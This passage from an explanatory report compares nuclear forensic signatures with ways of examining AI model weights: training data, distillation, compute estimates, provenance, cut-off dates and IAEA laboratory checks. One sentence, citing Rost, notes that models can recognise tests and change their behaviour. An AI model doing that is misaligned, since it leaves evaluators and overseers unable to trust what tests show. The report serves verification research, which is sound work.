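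A new model trained on 1,000 selected examples sorted news articles by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random examples and 88% for the real training data. Training a Llama model of 3 billion weights on the selected text also gave much better predictions than training it on random text. However, the selected text resembled the real training data hardly more than the random text did. Vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85.0% for the selected text and 85.1% for the random text, and a measure of difference in meaning was 1.329 and 1.331 respectively. The program had found text with a similar effect to the real data, which is useful for copying a model's abilities but poor evidence of what the developer used.

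An examiner might also ask a language model to interpret the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a correct answer may come from the language model's familiarity with popular public datasets rather than from the weights.

### Recognising the training method

Researchers know less about recognising training methods. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes weights as reflecting a model's architecture and the course of its training, but an examiner needs tests with known error rates.

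The best-developed work concerns distillation, in which one model learns from another and can become far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates its own test inputs, then uses the student's weights and the suspected teacher's answers to score the evidence of distillation. It improved detection accuracy over the best rival methods by 59.6% and 71.2% on two image-recognition tasks and by 20% on image generation. These figures do not measure how often the method raises false alarms, and the experiments did not include language models.

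Another method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes work by another group that detected distillation with more than 94% accuracy from the pattern of which weights a model uses. Both methods need a suspected teacher model to compare against.

An examiner can try membership inference on the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the training stage that reinforces successful attempts at a task. *OLMo-Detect* included such tasks, and its best test averaged an AUC of 0.67 across all the later training stages. A positive result would suggest that the developer used a certain set of problems, but it would not show how many attempts the model made at each.

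Training settings are also hard to recover, because different training histories can leave the same trace. Banaei and colleagues examined versions of their model saved during training. The developer had gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each piece of text changes the weights. Documents inserted near the beginning had an average initial effect of 0.084, of which 21% survived to the end. Near the end, the initial effect was only 0.022, but 82% survived. Both final effects were about 0.018, so an examiner with only the finished model could not have used the size of the effect to tell early documents from late ones. With a different learning-rate schedule, the final effects would probably have differed.

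### Calculating compute from size and data

The rule of thumb for pretraining compute introduced earlier is 6 × N × D, for N weights and D training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies it to many published models, including three with 8 billion weights:

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
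| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

An examiner counting the weights would get 8 billion for each model, even though their training compute differs 36-fold. The developers of these models disclosed D, but a developer trying to hide its training compute would not.

Good practice is not much help in guessing D, the number of training tokens. Hayes and colleagues used a well-known rule of 20 training tokens per weight, which would give 160 billion tokens for a model of this size. The three developers used between 6 and 225 times as many, partly because extra training improves a small model without increasing the compute needed to run it.

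The formula works for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of weights active for each token. If such a model has 1 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all the weights would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, well above it.

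Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model first generates its attempts and then trains on them. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses 2 × N × (tokens generated) + 6 × N × (tokens trained on), where N is the number of weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through a second, reference copy of the model. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on the best tenth. By the simpler formula, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three-quarters of the total, and training takes 6 × 10²³. Even an examiner who knew exactly which tokens had changed the weights would miss most of the compute, because it went into generating attempts that were discarded before training.

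If the weights are secret, the examiner must also estimate N. Li estimates it by asking a model 1,400 questions about obscure facts, reasoning that a model must store such facts because it cannot work them out. On 93 models of known size, the score tracked the number of weights well, but the 90% range for a single estimate spans about a factor of three in each direction. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses memorised text to set minimum sizes for 21 closed models.

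### Reasoning back from capability

An examiner could instead measure what a model can do and estimate how much compute such a model normally needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

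A model's training compute is hard to estimate from its capability because the relationship between the two keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Suppose a model performs as well as one that took 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train two years earlier. At that rate, its developer might have needed only 10²⁵. If the true gain were threefold or twelvefold a year, the figure would be 4 × 10²⁵ or 2.5 × 10²⁴, a 16-fold range. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so an examiner cannot know how far ahead of the average a particular developer is.

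This has already misled outsiders. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worries that it undermines agreements that rely on tracking compute. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

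Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. An examiner also cannot determine training compute from it, because a more efficient developer can reach the same loss with less compute.

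### Asking the developer for records

A verifier who can demand training records can check a developer's account of how a model was trained instead of having to reconstruct it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer provide a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely.

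The most direct check is to pick a segment of the transcript, repeat the training from its first checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small random differences in the hardware prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to set a tolerance. If the developer had faked 10% of the segments, a verifier who repeated 20 at random would have an 88% chance of picking at least one fake (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% were fake, the chance would be 18%.

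Another check takes less compute and covers every segment. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier scores a sample of each segment's text in the neighbouring checkpoints and looks for a jump in prediction accuracy between the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the developer claimed to have used text that the model never trained on, the jump will be missing. By comparing the sample with text that was certainly not in the training data, the verifier can also estimate the largest share of a segment that the developer could have skipped. This is membership inference under much better conditions than usual, because the verifier has checkpoints from immediately before and after the model trained on the text, and plenty of text to average over.

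A dishonest developer could still invent a training history that ends in the right weights, for example by claiming that the "random" starting weights happened to be close to the finished model. Choi and colleagues therefore want developers to commit in advance to a random seed, a number that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then cannot choose convenient starting weights or order the data to steer the result.

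In experiments with two kinds of small language model, these checks detected a wide range of attempted fakes, including all the attacks published against an earlier scheme. They added as little as 1.3% to the original training compute. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the checks are provably secure, and they expect small substitutions to go undetected. The verifier must also see the training data and weights, which companies and governments guard closely.

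With a verified transcript, the verifier knows D and can calculate the pretraining compute directly. To make the reinforcement learning compute calculable too, the developer would also have to record the attempts it discarded. But a transcript covers only the model that the developer submits. If a state trains a second model in secret, it will supply no records, and a verifier who obtains a copy will have only the weights to work from.

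## How closely do nuclear signatures correspond to signatures in models?

Most nuclear signatures have some counterpart in an AI model, but only one counterpart supports an equally strong inference. In this table, a "close" match works much like the nuclear signature, a "partial" match supports a weaker conclusion, and "absent" means that no known feature of the weights serves the same function. Isotope ratios have two rows because analysts use them for two purposes.

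| Nuclear signature | Nearest counterpart in a model | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope ratios, to show enrichment | Training compute | Absent | Weights do not record how many operations produced them. |
| Isotope ratios, to show source material | Proportions of different texts in the training data | Partial | Examiners need reference models with known mixtures. |
| Age | Knowledge cut-off date | Partial | It shows the earliest date at which training could have ended. |
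| Impurities | Memorised text and odd tokens | Partial | Both are accidental leftovers, but many developers share texts and tokenizers. |
| Shape | Architecture | Partial | It narrows the search, but anyone can copy a published design. |
| Match with a reference item | Weight similarity to a parent model | Close | Both methods need a known item, and weights give more to compare. |
| Bomb debris | Output behaviour | Partial | Two models can give similar answers without sharing weights. |

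### Matching a known item

Nuclear analysts compare a seized powder with samples from known plants, much as examiners compare a model with possible parents. The model examiners have the easier task. For example, developers often merge two models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.60 in the other and 0.30 in the merged model, the second parent contributed 25%, and thousands of other weights should give the same answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses this relationship to calculate each parent's share from a small sample of weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

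Uranium mixes in the same way, but it has only a few isotopes to measure, so very different mixtures can have the same average.

Model examiners, like nuclear analysts, depend on reference collections. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) warns that a formal test needs enough comparable models, which may not exist for a rare architecture. Its test of model weights separated descendants from independently trained models, but the paper recommends checking the result against release records and other evidence before drawing conclusions about origin. When a model has several possible ancestors, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list that should include every true one at a chosen level of confidence, much like a nuclear analyst's list of plants that the measurements have not excluded. The tests of this method covered models with 135 million to 3 billion weights,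 far smaller than the largest current ones.

A shared architecture is much weaker evidence that two models are related than a match between their weights. The dimensions of a fuel pellet could lead investigators to the Ignalina power station, the only one then using that type of fuel. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture, and 141 of the 210 pairs were unrelated. An examiner who relied on architecture would have wrongly linked all 141.

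Finer patterns in the weights are more useful, just as the grains in a pellet are more informative than its diameter. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. It could distinguish independently trained models by how the strength of each weight matrix was spread over its main directions. To distinguish models with the same parent, it compared the directions themselves.

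When the weights are unavailable, an examiner has to work from the model's answers, as analysts work from debris after a nuclear explosion. Unlike debris, which contains atoms from the bomb, the answers contain none of the weights, so a model trained on another model's outputs may look like a descendant of that model. The weight test in *Training Leaves Traces* distinguished distilled models from true descendants, so an examiner who later obtains the weights can use such a test to tell the two apart.

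### Dates, mixtures and leftovers

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date of the latest events covered by its training data. If it correctly describes events of June 2026 without a search tool, some of that data must have been written after they happened. But nothing builds up in a stored model over time the way thorium builds up in stored uranium. A model trained in 2030 only on text written before 2025 would look at least five years old.

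*FinCutBench* (2026) estimates models' cut-offs by testing what they know about finance. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date was February 2025, the same month Anthropic gives as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. The training data ran until July 2025, so the last five months of text gave the model too little knowledge for the test to detect. This is probably because people keep writing about events for months after they happen. For the newer Haiku 5.5, all three dates were June 2026.

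A model may also have several cut-offs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found this in several models and suggests that different stages of training may be responsible. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cut-off its developer states, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The latest possible date for a published model's training is its release date. For a secret model, it is the day the examiner obtained the copy.

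Estimating the mixture of training data is the nearest equivalent to using isotopes to identify source material. *WARP* (2026) compares a model's weights with those of reference models to estimate how much of each kind of text the developer used. On average, its best version missed the true shares by 4.6 percentage points for Google's BERT and 10.4 for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, both very small models by current standards. The signature is comparative because the examiner needs reference models trained on known data.

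Some researchers have borrowed nuclear vocabulary. In *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (2025), Qi, Yin and colleagues call different words that mean the same thing in a passage "information isotopes". They show a model the passage with several such words to choose from, and check whether it picks the original. Across six commercial models, the models picked the original for 76.1% of nouns in news articles from 2022, which they had probably trained on, and for 54.5% in articles from 2024, which were too recent to be in their training data. If an examiner tested 100 nouns, chance would shift the result by about 5 percentage points, so the 21.6-point gap would be easy to see.

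With 40 short texts, the method identified training data with more than 99% accuracy. However, all the training articles were older than the comparison articles. A model might predict the right word in a 2022 story because other reports of the same event were in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in membership tests that use recent texts for comparison, and it makes the 99% figure hard to rely on.

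Odd tokens resemble impurities more closely. OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer has a token for the username of someone who posted constantly in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. The username was common in the text used to build the tokenizer, and nobody noticed it. Such a token is a good clue to where the tokenizer came from, but a developer who adopts the tokenizer also gets the token, whatever text the new model trains on.

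### Laws and planted marks

The half-life of uranium-234 is a physical constant that no operator can change. Enrichment also conserves the total amount of uranium, so it leaves depleted uranium behind, and an inspector can ask where that material went.

No such law links a model's weights to its training history. Training compute is not conserved in any form that an examiner could look for later, because the electricity becomes heat, and a developer can delete failed or abandoned attempts without changing the finished weights. Examiners have rules of thumb for how much compute a given capability needs, but these quickly become outdated as methods improve. The owner can also alter the evidence. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes techniques for editing individual facts in a model's weights, which an owner could use to add recent facts to an old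 model and make it look newer.

The nearest thing models have to a physical law is a pattern that people create in advance by watermarking text. One common method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put about half of all tokens on a "green list" at each position. The program that writes the text slightly favours green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text leaves detectable traces. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) explains that the term "radioactive" refers to the residue that radioactive substances leave in the environment.

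*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test. The examiner runs the suspect model on watermarked text, records its most likely next token at each position, and counts how many are green. If half of all tokens are green, a model that was not trained on watermarked text should score about 5,000 out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A score of 5,250 would arise by chance about three times in ten million. The examiner must leave out repeated phrases, because the model might copy a green token from earlier in the text.

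The examiner can calculate this false-alarm rate without any reference models, which is rare in AI model forensics. But the test works only if someone watermarked the text before the developer trained on it, and only with watermarks that favour particular tokens. WaterMax, which does not favour particular tokens, leaves no such trace. The 2024 study found that traces of unwatermarked text were hard to detect under realistic conditions. The method is therefore more like a tracer that a chemist adds to a reaction than the natural decay of uranium.

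No physical law links a model to the compute used to train it, but a record made during training could provide that link. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip. The processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and pass the count on as a receipt. A verifier could then trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add up all the compute that went into the model.

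In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a method in which developers record quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour during training, and a verifier replays occasional segments of the training to check the fingerprints. They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. A verifier can use the records to check that a particular text was not in the training data, which is very hard to show from a finished model.

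### Residue and product

Particles escape from an enrichment plant whether or not its operators want them to, but an examiner can study a model's weights only if the owner publishes them or hands them over, or if someone leaks or steals them. Zhu and colleagues could trace Miqu to Llama 2 only because someone had leaked Miqu.

Data centres unavoidably emit heat and draw a lot of electricity, so an analyst might locate a large one from satellite images or power-grid records. But heat shows only that chips are running, not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. It is far less specific evidence than a uranium particle enriched to 90%.

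Someone examining a model's weights has the product of training, whereas dust is a residue of the nuclear process. This is partly an advantage. A file of weights is complete, while analysts may miss the one important particle on a cloth, and fallout may contain too little of the volatile elements. The weights are also what matters most, since the examiner can run the model and find out what it can do.

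The drawback is that an inspector who takes a copy of the weights has the whole model, whereas a speck of uranium on a cloth is far too little to make a bomb. States and companies would probably insist that examiners work on site or see only selected measurements.

Inspectors worked under similar restrictions under New START, a missile treaty between the United States and Russia. The host could drape a soft cover over the front of an opened missile, so inspectors could count the warheads without learning their technical details. Bin Adil and Aamir's method works from a sample of a model's weights, so it might let inspectors check the model without seeing all of them.

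Dust can also reveal work that a facility's operators abandoned, because particles left by a failed experiment may stay in a building for years. But if a developer trains ten models and deletes nine, the remaining model's weights hold no traces of the others unless it was derived from one of them or trained on their outputs.

### Copies and candidates

Laboratories can all test exact copies of a model, which they can't do with a nuclear sample. Measuring a particle in a mass spectrometer destroys at least part of it, and two pieces of the same sampling cloth carry different particles. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and any number of laboratories can have a copy. Material from an inspector's shoes can't contaminate the file, as it can a cloth. Laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing checksums, which are short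 codes calculated from the whole file. Any disagreement between their results must then come from their methods.

The spread of particles through a building gives a nuclear inspector some clues about where the material has been, but copies of a model are identical, so a copy carries no such clues. A model found on a server in one country might have come from anywhere, and only outside evidence, such as access logs, could show how it got there.

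Model forensics also involves many more possible sources. Fewer than twenty states enrich uranium, whereas developers have published well over a million models on Hugging Face. If a test wrongly flagged one unrelated candidate in 100,000, a search through a million models would produce about ten false matches, while a comparison with twenty enrichment programmes would probably produce none.

The difference is smaller for the models that governments worry about most. Few developers can afford the largest training runs, and many published models are derived from a few parent models, so an examiner can start with those developers and parent models. Baker (2023) also points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the production of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than uranium mining and processing.

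### What published comparisons conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The review also reports limits to the popular comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

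*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) raises an objection that applies directly to forensics. Chemical weapons inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A treaty that limited training compute would avoid that judgement, but compute is the quantity examiners are least able to determine from weights. The paper recommends continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections when something looks unusual.

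Baker is more optimistic about checking chips. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. But Baker finds "no obvious analogues" in AI for environmental sampling, and nuclear arms control offers no precedent for detecting violations from software or a trained model.

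One of Baker's lessons does apply to weights. Declarations help verifiers even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought barite, a heavy mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A state that had to declare a model's parent, cut-off date and main data sources would give an examiner several statements to test.

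Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The article discusses three in detail:

- A public database of news, research and company announcements about AI is highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it.
- Voluntary reporting by developers is moderately feasible.
- Compulsory lists of data-centre hardware are the least feasible for now, because no international body could demand them.

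All three rely on what others publish or declare. Krawec never mentions environmental sampling. The review leaves the other 21 tools to an appendix that the published proceedings do not include, so it neither offers a counterpart for environmental sampling nor rules one out.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rejects the analogy more firmly. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but "AI capabilities have no equivalent", because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour.

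This objection is strong against using tests to certify that a model is harmless, but weaker against tracing a model's origin. An examiner can compare two sets of weights without running either model, so neither can behave differently during the comparison. Swipe sampling has a limit similar to the one Rost describes, since a clean swipe does not prove that a country has no secret plant.

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. An examiner can use a known model's weights to check whether its declaration is correct. To check completeness, a verifier must first learn that an undeclared model exists, and its weights are no help until someone obtains a copy.

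Inspectors have rarely relied on dust for that first lead either. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and the IAEA's own procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four. An intelligence agency could equally tip off a verifier about a secret model. But nuclear inspectors following up a tip can still take swipe samples from the walls after the operators have removed their equipment. If a data centre's operators had securely erased the model, inspectors might find the chips but would have no weights to examine.

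## How do nuclear laboratories check their own results?

A government accused on the basis of a few particles can reply that the laboratory made a mistake. Someone may have contaminated the cloth, trusted a badly calibrated instrument or seen what they expected to see. The IAEA tries to catch such mistakes by spreading the work among many laboratories and testing those laboratories, often without telling them which samples are tests.

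### Who does the work and who pays

In mid-2025 the IAEA listed 26 outside laboratories in the NWAL, located in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and at the European Commission. Each laboratory qualifies for particular kinds of work. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, from the American government laboratory SRNL, lists five kinds: environmental samples, nuclear material, material characterisation, heavy water, and reference materials with quality control. Wagman counts only 16 outside laboratories that may analyse environmental samples.

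A laboratory takes two to five years to qualify. It needs suitable buildings, instruments and experience, and must measure accurately enough. *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011), a report on a test of particle laboratories, gives the standard that the organisers agreed with the IAEA. A laboratory should measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 to within 1%. It should also measure the rarer isotopes when these make up more than one atom in a million, and otherwise report an upper limit.

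The IAEA pays for core work such as inspections from its regular budget. It depends heavily on member states to contribute money, equipment or services for new or better capabilities. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 priorities that most need this outside help, including quality control for particle analysis, replacement instruments and more laboratory capacity.

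*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* attributes the laboratory shortage to inspectors collecting more environmental samples, up from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the network hardly grew. By 2024 an average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. New laboratories need years to qualify, so the IAEA has also asked existing members to do more. Microscopy Australia's *Microanalysis for International Atomic Energy Agency* (2022) reports that the University of Western Australia, a member since 2012, raised its contribution from 20 samples a year to 40, a small part of the network's total increase.

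### Catching errors between the wall and the report

The first protection is the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample and when. Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, describe samples travelling to Seibersdorf under seal. If a seal were broken, the IAEA would know that somebody might have swapped or tampered with the cloth. Seals can't detect contamination from an inspector's dirty gloves, so inspectors also take the pre-inspection check swipe.

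The coded labels guard against bias from an analyst's expectations. An analyst who knew that a cloth came from a suspected country might search it longer for enriched particles, or accept an odd reading without repeating it. The labels also make it harder for staff at a government laboratory to shield an ally or incriminate a rival, because they would have to guess which country the cloth came from. An expert might still recognise a plant from an unusual mixture of isotopes. The IAEA's own evaluators have to know the country, because they compare the results with its declaration.

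Ordinary dust contains natural uranium, so opening a sample in the laboratory can contaminate it. At Seibersdorf, technicians filter and pressurise the air, and staff pass through air showers before entering. Analysts check these precautions with a blank swipe, an unused cloth that goes through the same steps as the real swipes. If they find uranium on the blank, it came from the cloth, the kit or the laboratory. But this check misses a stray particle that lands only on a real sample.

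Sending parts of one sample to different laboratories can expose contamination or a faulty instrument in one of them. In 2024 the average sample yielded about two subsamples. The check is stronger if the laboratories use different methods, since two instruments of the same type may share a fault.

Laboratories can also disagree when neither has made a mistake, because they receive different particles. Suppose unusual particles are so rare on a wall that each of two laboratories finds one on average. Each laboratory then has about a 37% chance of finding none, and there is about a 47% chance that exactly one of the two will report an unusual particle.

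When a result conflicts with a state's declaration, the IAEA can have the sample measured again and collect new ones, according to Cooley and colleagues. It also archives samples. The same steps can help settle a disagreement between laboratories. Measuring the same particle again tests the instrument, and measuring another cloth from the same place tests whether the particle was really on the wall. If one laboratory keeps finding the same odd uranium in samples from unrelated countries, the uranium probably came from the laboratory. Kuhn and Fischer, in *Environmental Sampling Information*, explain that analysts can search the IAEA's database of results for such trends across countries and types of facility.

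The IAEA also sends laboratories control samples of known content, and Dixit reports that it mixes them in with the real ones. Analysts don't know which samples are controls, so they can't take special care over them. Staff compare the results with the known content and use the database to track each laboratory's performance.

The small number of samples limits what the IAEA can learn about any one laboratory. A laboratory might analyse 40 samples a year, four of them clean controls, and wrongly find enriched uranium in one clean sample out of 20 on average. The IAEA would then have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of catching at least one such mistake in a year. To have a 95% chance, it would need 59 controls, which would take almost 15 years. Combining the controls of all the laboratories gives a better estimate of the average error rate, but the average can be low even if one laboratory is careless.

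### Particles made to a known recipe

Every mass spectrometer detects light and heavy atoms with slightly different efficiency. An analyst corrects for this by measuring a reference material of known composition. If a reference particle with a true isotope ratio of 0.0341 reads as 0.0338, the analyst multiplies later readings by about 1.009. Repeating a measurement on the same instrument would not reveal the bias, because the second result would be wrong in the same direction.

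Making suitable particles is difficult. In 2011 Truyens and colleagues called the lack of certified reference particles a significant drawback. For their own test, they broke a glass vial of uranium hexafluoride in a chamber of damp air. The gas reacted within moments to form tiny particles, much as it does when it leaks from an enrichment plant, and these settled on graphite discs. The group then heated the discs to turn the particles into oxide.

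*Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material and Results of the NUSIMEP-9* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled way to make reference particles. A German research centre at Jülich used a vibrating opening to turn a uranium solution into an aerosol, which yielded oxide particles about one micrometre wide. One laboratory measured the solution beforehand, and the IAEA washed particles off some discs to confirm that their isotopic composition had not changed. Jülich has since also made highly enriched reference particles, which were previously unavailable even though a finding of highly enriched uranium has the most serious consequences for a state.

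Laboratories also discuss their performance with one another. Their representatives met annually to do this in the early years of the programme, and participants in a technical meeting at the IAEA in October 2011 recommended changes to the tests.

### How accurate the laboratories were

The European Commission's NUSIMEP programme, which began in 1996, sends identical samples of known composition to many laboratories and scores their results. In the 2011 round, 24 laboratories registered and 17 returned results, seven of them from the IAEA's network.

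Each participant received two graphite discs of unknown composition. One disc carried only particles with 0.9% uranium-235, and the other carried a mixture of 0.9% and 3.3% particles. Participants had to work out which disc was which and measure ten particles of each kind.

The organisers scored each answer by dividing its error by an allowance, which for uranium-235 was 0.5% of the true ratio. They rated a score of up to 2 as satisfactory and a score above 3 as unsatisfactory. A laboratory therefore had to be within 1% to pass, and clearly failed if it was more than 1.5% out. The table gives the satisfactory answers out of all those scored:

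| Particles measured | Uranium-234 | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, on the single-composition disc | 8 of 12 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 11 |
| 0.9%, on the mixed disc | 6 of 11 | 7 of 17 | 8 of 10 |
| 3.3%, on the mixed disc | 9 of 11 | 6 of 17 | 9 of 11 |

Laboratories seem to have done best on uranium-236, the rarest isotope, but only because the organisers allowed far larger errors for it. Any answer from zero to twice the true ratio was satisfactory. The three failures on the first disc must have been more than two and a half times the true ratio. Errors that large could matter to an inspector trying to establish whether uranium had been in a reactor.

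The poor scores for uranium-235 are less worrying than they look, because an error of 1.5% would change a reading of 3.3% to about 3.25% or 3.35%, still far below the enrichment of bomb material. But one participant reported ratios between ten and 100,000 times too high, which looks like a mistake in units or typing. Another participant asked to submit results by spreadsheet to avoid copying errors.

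The group also included laboratories that do little or no such work for inspectors, so the scores do not measure how well the IAEA's network performs. All three laboratories that used the large-magnet ion-beam instrument did very well on every isotope.

A second score compared each laboratory's error with its own stated uncertainty. Two laboratories measured uranium-234 on the first disc with the same type of instrument. One result was 11% too low and the other 14% too high. The first laboratory had stated an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 21%, so its result was imprecise but the error was within the stated uncertainty. The second had stated 3.5%, which made its error about 3.5 standard deviations. An accused state would have more reason to complain about the second laboratory, because an evaluator would have relied on its figure. Some participants based their uncertainty only on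 the spread of repeated measurements, which leaves out any constant bias.

One participating laboratory reported foreign particles on both its discs. The organisers checked other discs from the same batches, found only the two kinds of uranium they had put there, and concluded that the contamination had happened in that laboratory. With a real swipe, nobody would have known beforehand what the cloth should carry, and the same particles might have raised questions about the state that supplied the swipe.

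The round tested how well laboratories measure particles more than how well they find them. One participant estimated that a disc held 170,000 uranium particles, and there was no ordinary dust to search through. The October 2011 meeting recommended adding dust and a third, much rarer kind of particle. Thirty laboratories registered for the ninth round, which still used particles of a single composition, although participants could now also estimate the mass of uranium in each.

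### Exercises built around a fictional crime

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal association of scientists, police and regulators founded in 1996, runs tests for laboratories that investigate smuggled material. It sends volunteer laboratories real nuclear material along with an invented case. The laboratories report after 24 hours, one week and two months, so the organisers can see what an investigator would know at each stage.

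Laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation took part in the fifth exercise, which ended in 2017, according to *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques of nuclear forensic analysis*. In the scenario, police in an imaginary country had found one uranium fuel pellet in a courier's package and another in a load of scrap metal. The drivers carrying them were brothers. Participants had to compare the pellets and say whether either came from one of two named factories.

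The pellets were designed so that bulk analysis, which measures average composition, could not tell them apart. A French manufacturer had made both from one part uranium enriched to 4.5% uranium-235 and five parts at 0.3%, so both averaged (4.5 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ 6 = 1%. In one pellet, the enriched powder remained in separate patches. All participants measured the pellets' radiation on the first day, and most measured the isotopes more precisely within a week, but these measurements could not distinguish the pellets. Some laboratories also got inconsistent readings from the patchy pellet, because a small piece could contain too many patches or too few.

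Seven laboratories solved the problem with ion beams, compared with two that had used them in the previous exercise. Another laboratory recorded the radiation from each pellet on an imaging plate, which showed the patches directly. Most participants could also see from the pellets' size and surface that they had been pressed differently.

Laboratories also had trouble with simple measurements. Their stated uncertainties for weighing a pellet varied 200-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.02 grams. Fourteen laboratories reported densities, and their figures for one pellet tended to be lower than the manufacturer's. The organisers would not have noticed this shared error if they had only compared the laboratories with one another.

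The eighth exercise, code-named Red Tutu, ended with a review meeting in Bucharest in May 2026. PNNL (2026), an American national laboratory that helps to run the series, calls it the largest so far, with 27 laboratories and 17 law enforcement agencies. Participants examined four uranium materials from two fictional crime scenes. An optional part covered ordinary evidence, including cartridge cases, torn tape, fingerprints, DNA and chinchilla hair. CVŘ (2026), the research centre that coordinated the Czech entry, says police, firefighters and several laboratories rehearsed the whole investigation, from securing the scene to comparing the uranium with reference libraries. The next exercise should start in the autumn of 2028.

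These exercises are for learning, and the organisers keep the laboratories anonymous. In the fifth exercise, each laboratory appeared in the results under the name of a flower. Anonymity may make laboratories more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means a court cannot use the results to find out how often a particular laboratory is wrong.

### A small and private circle

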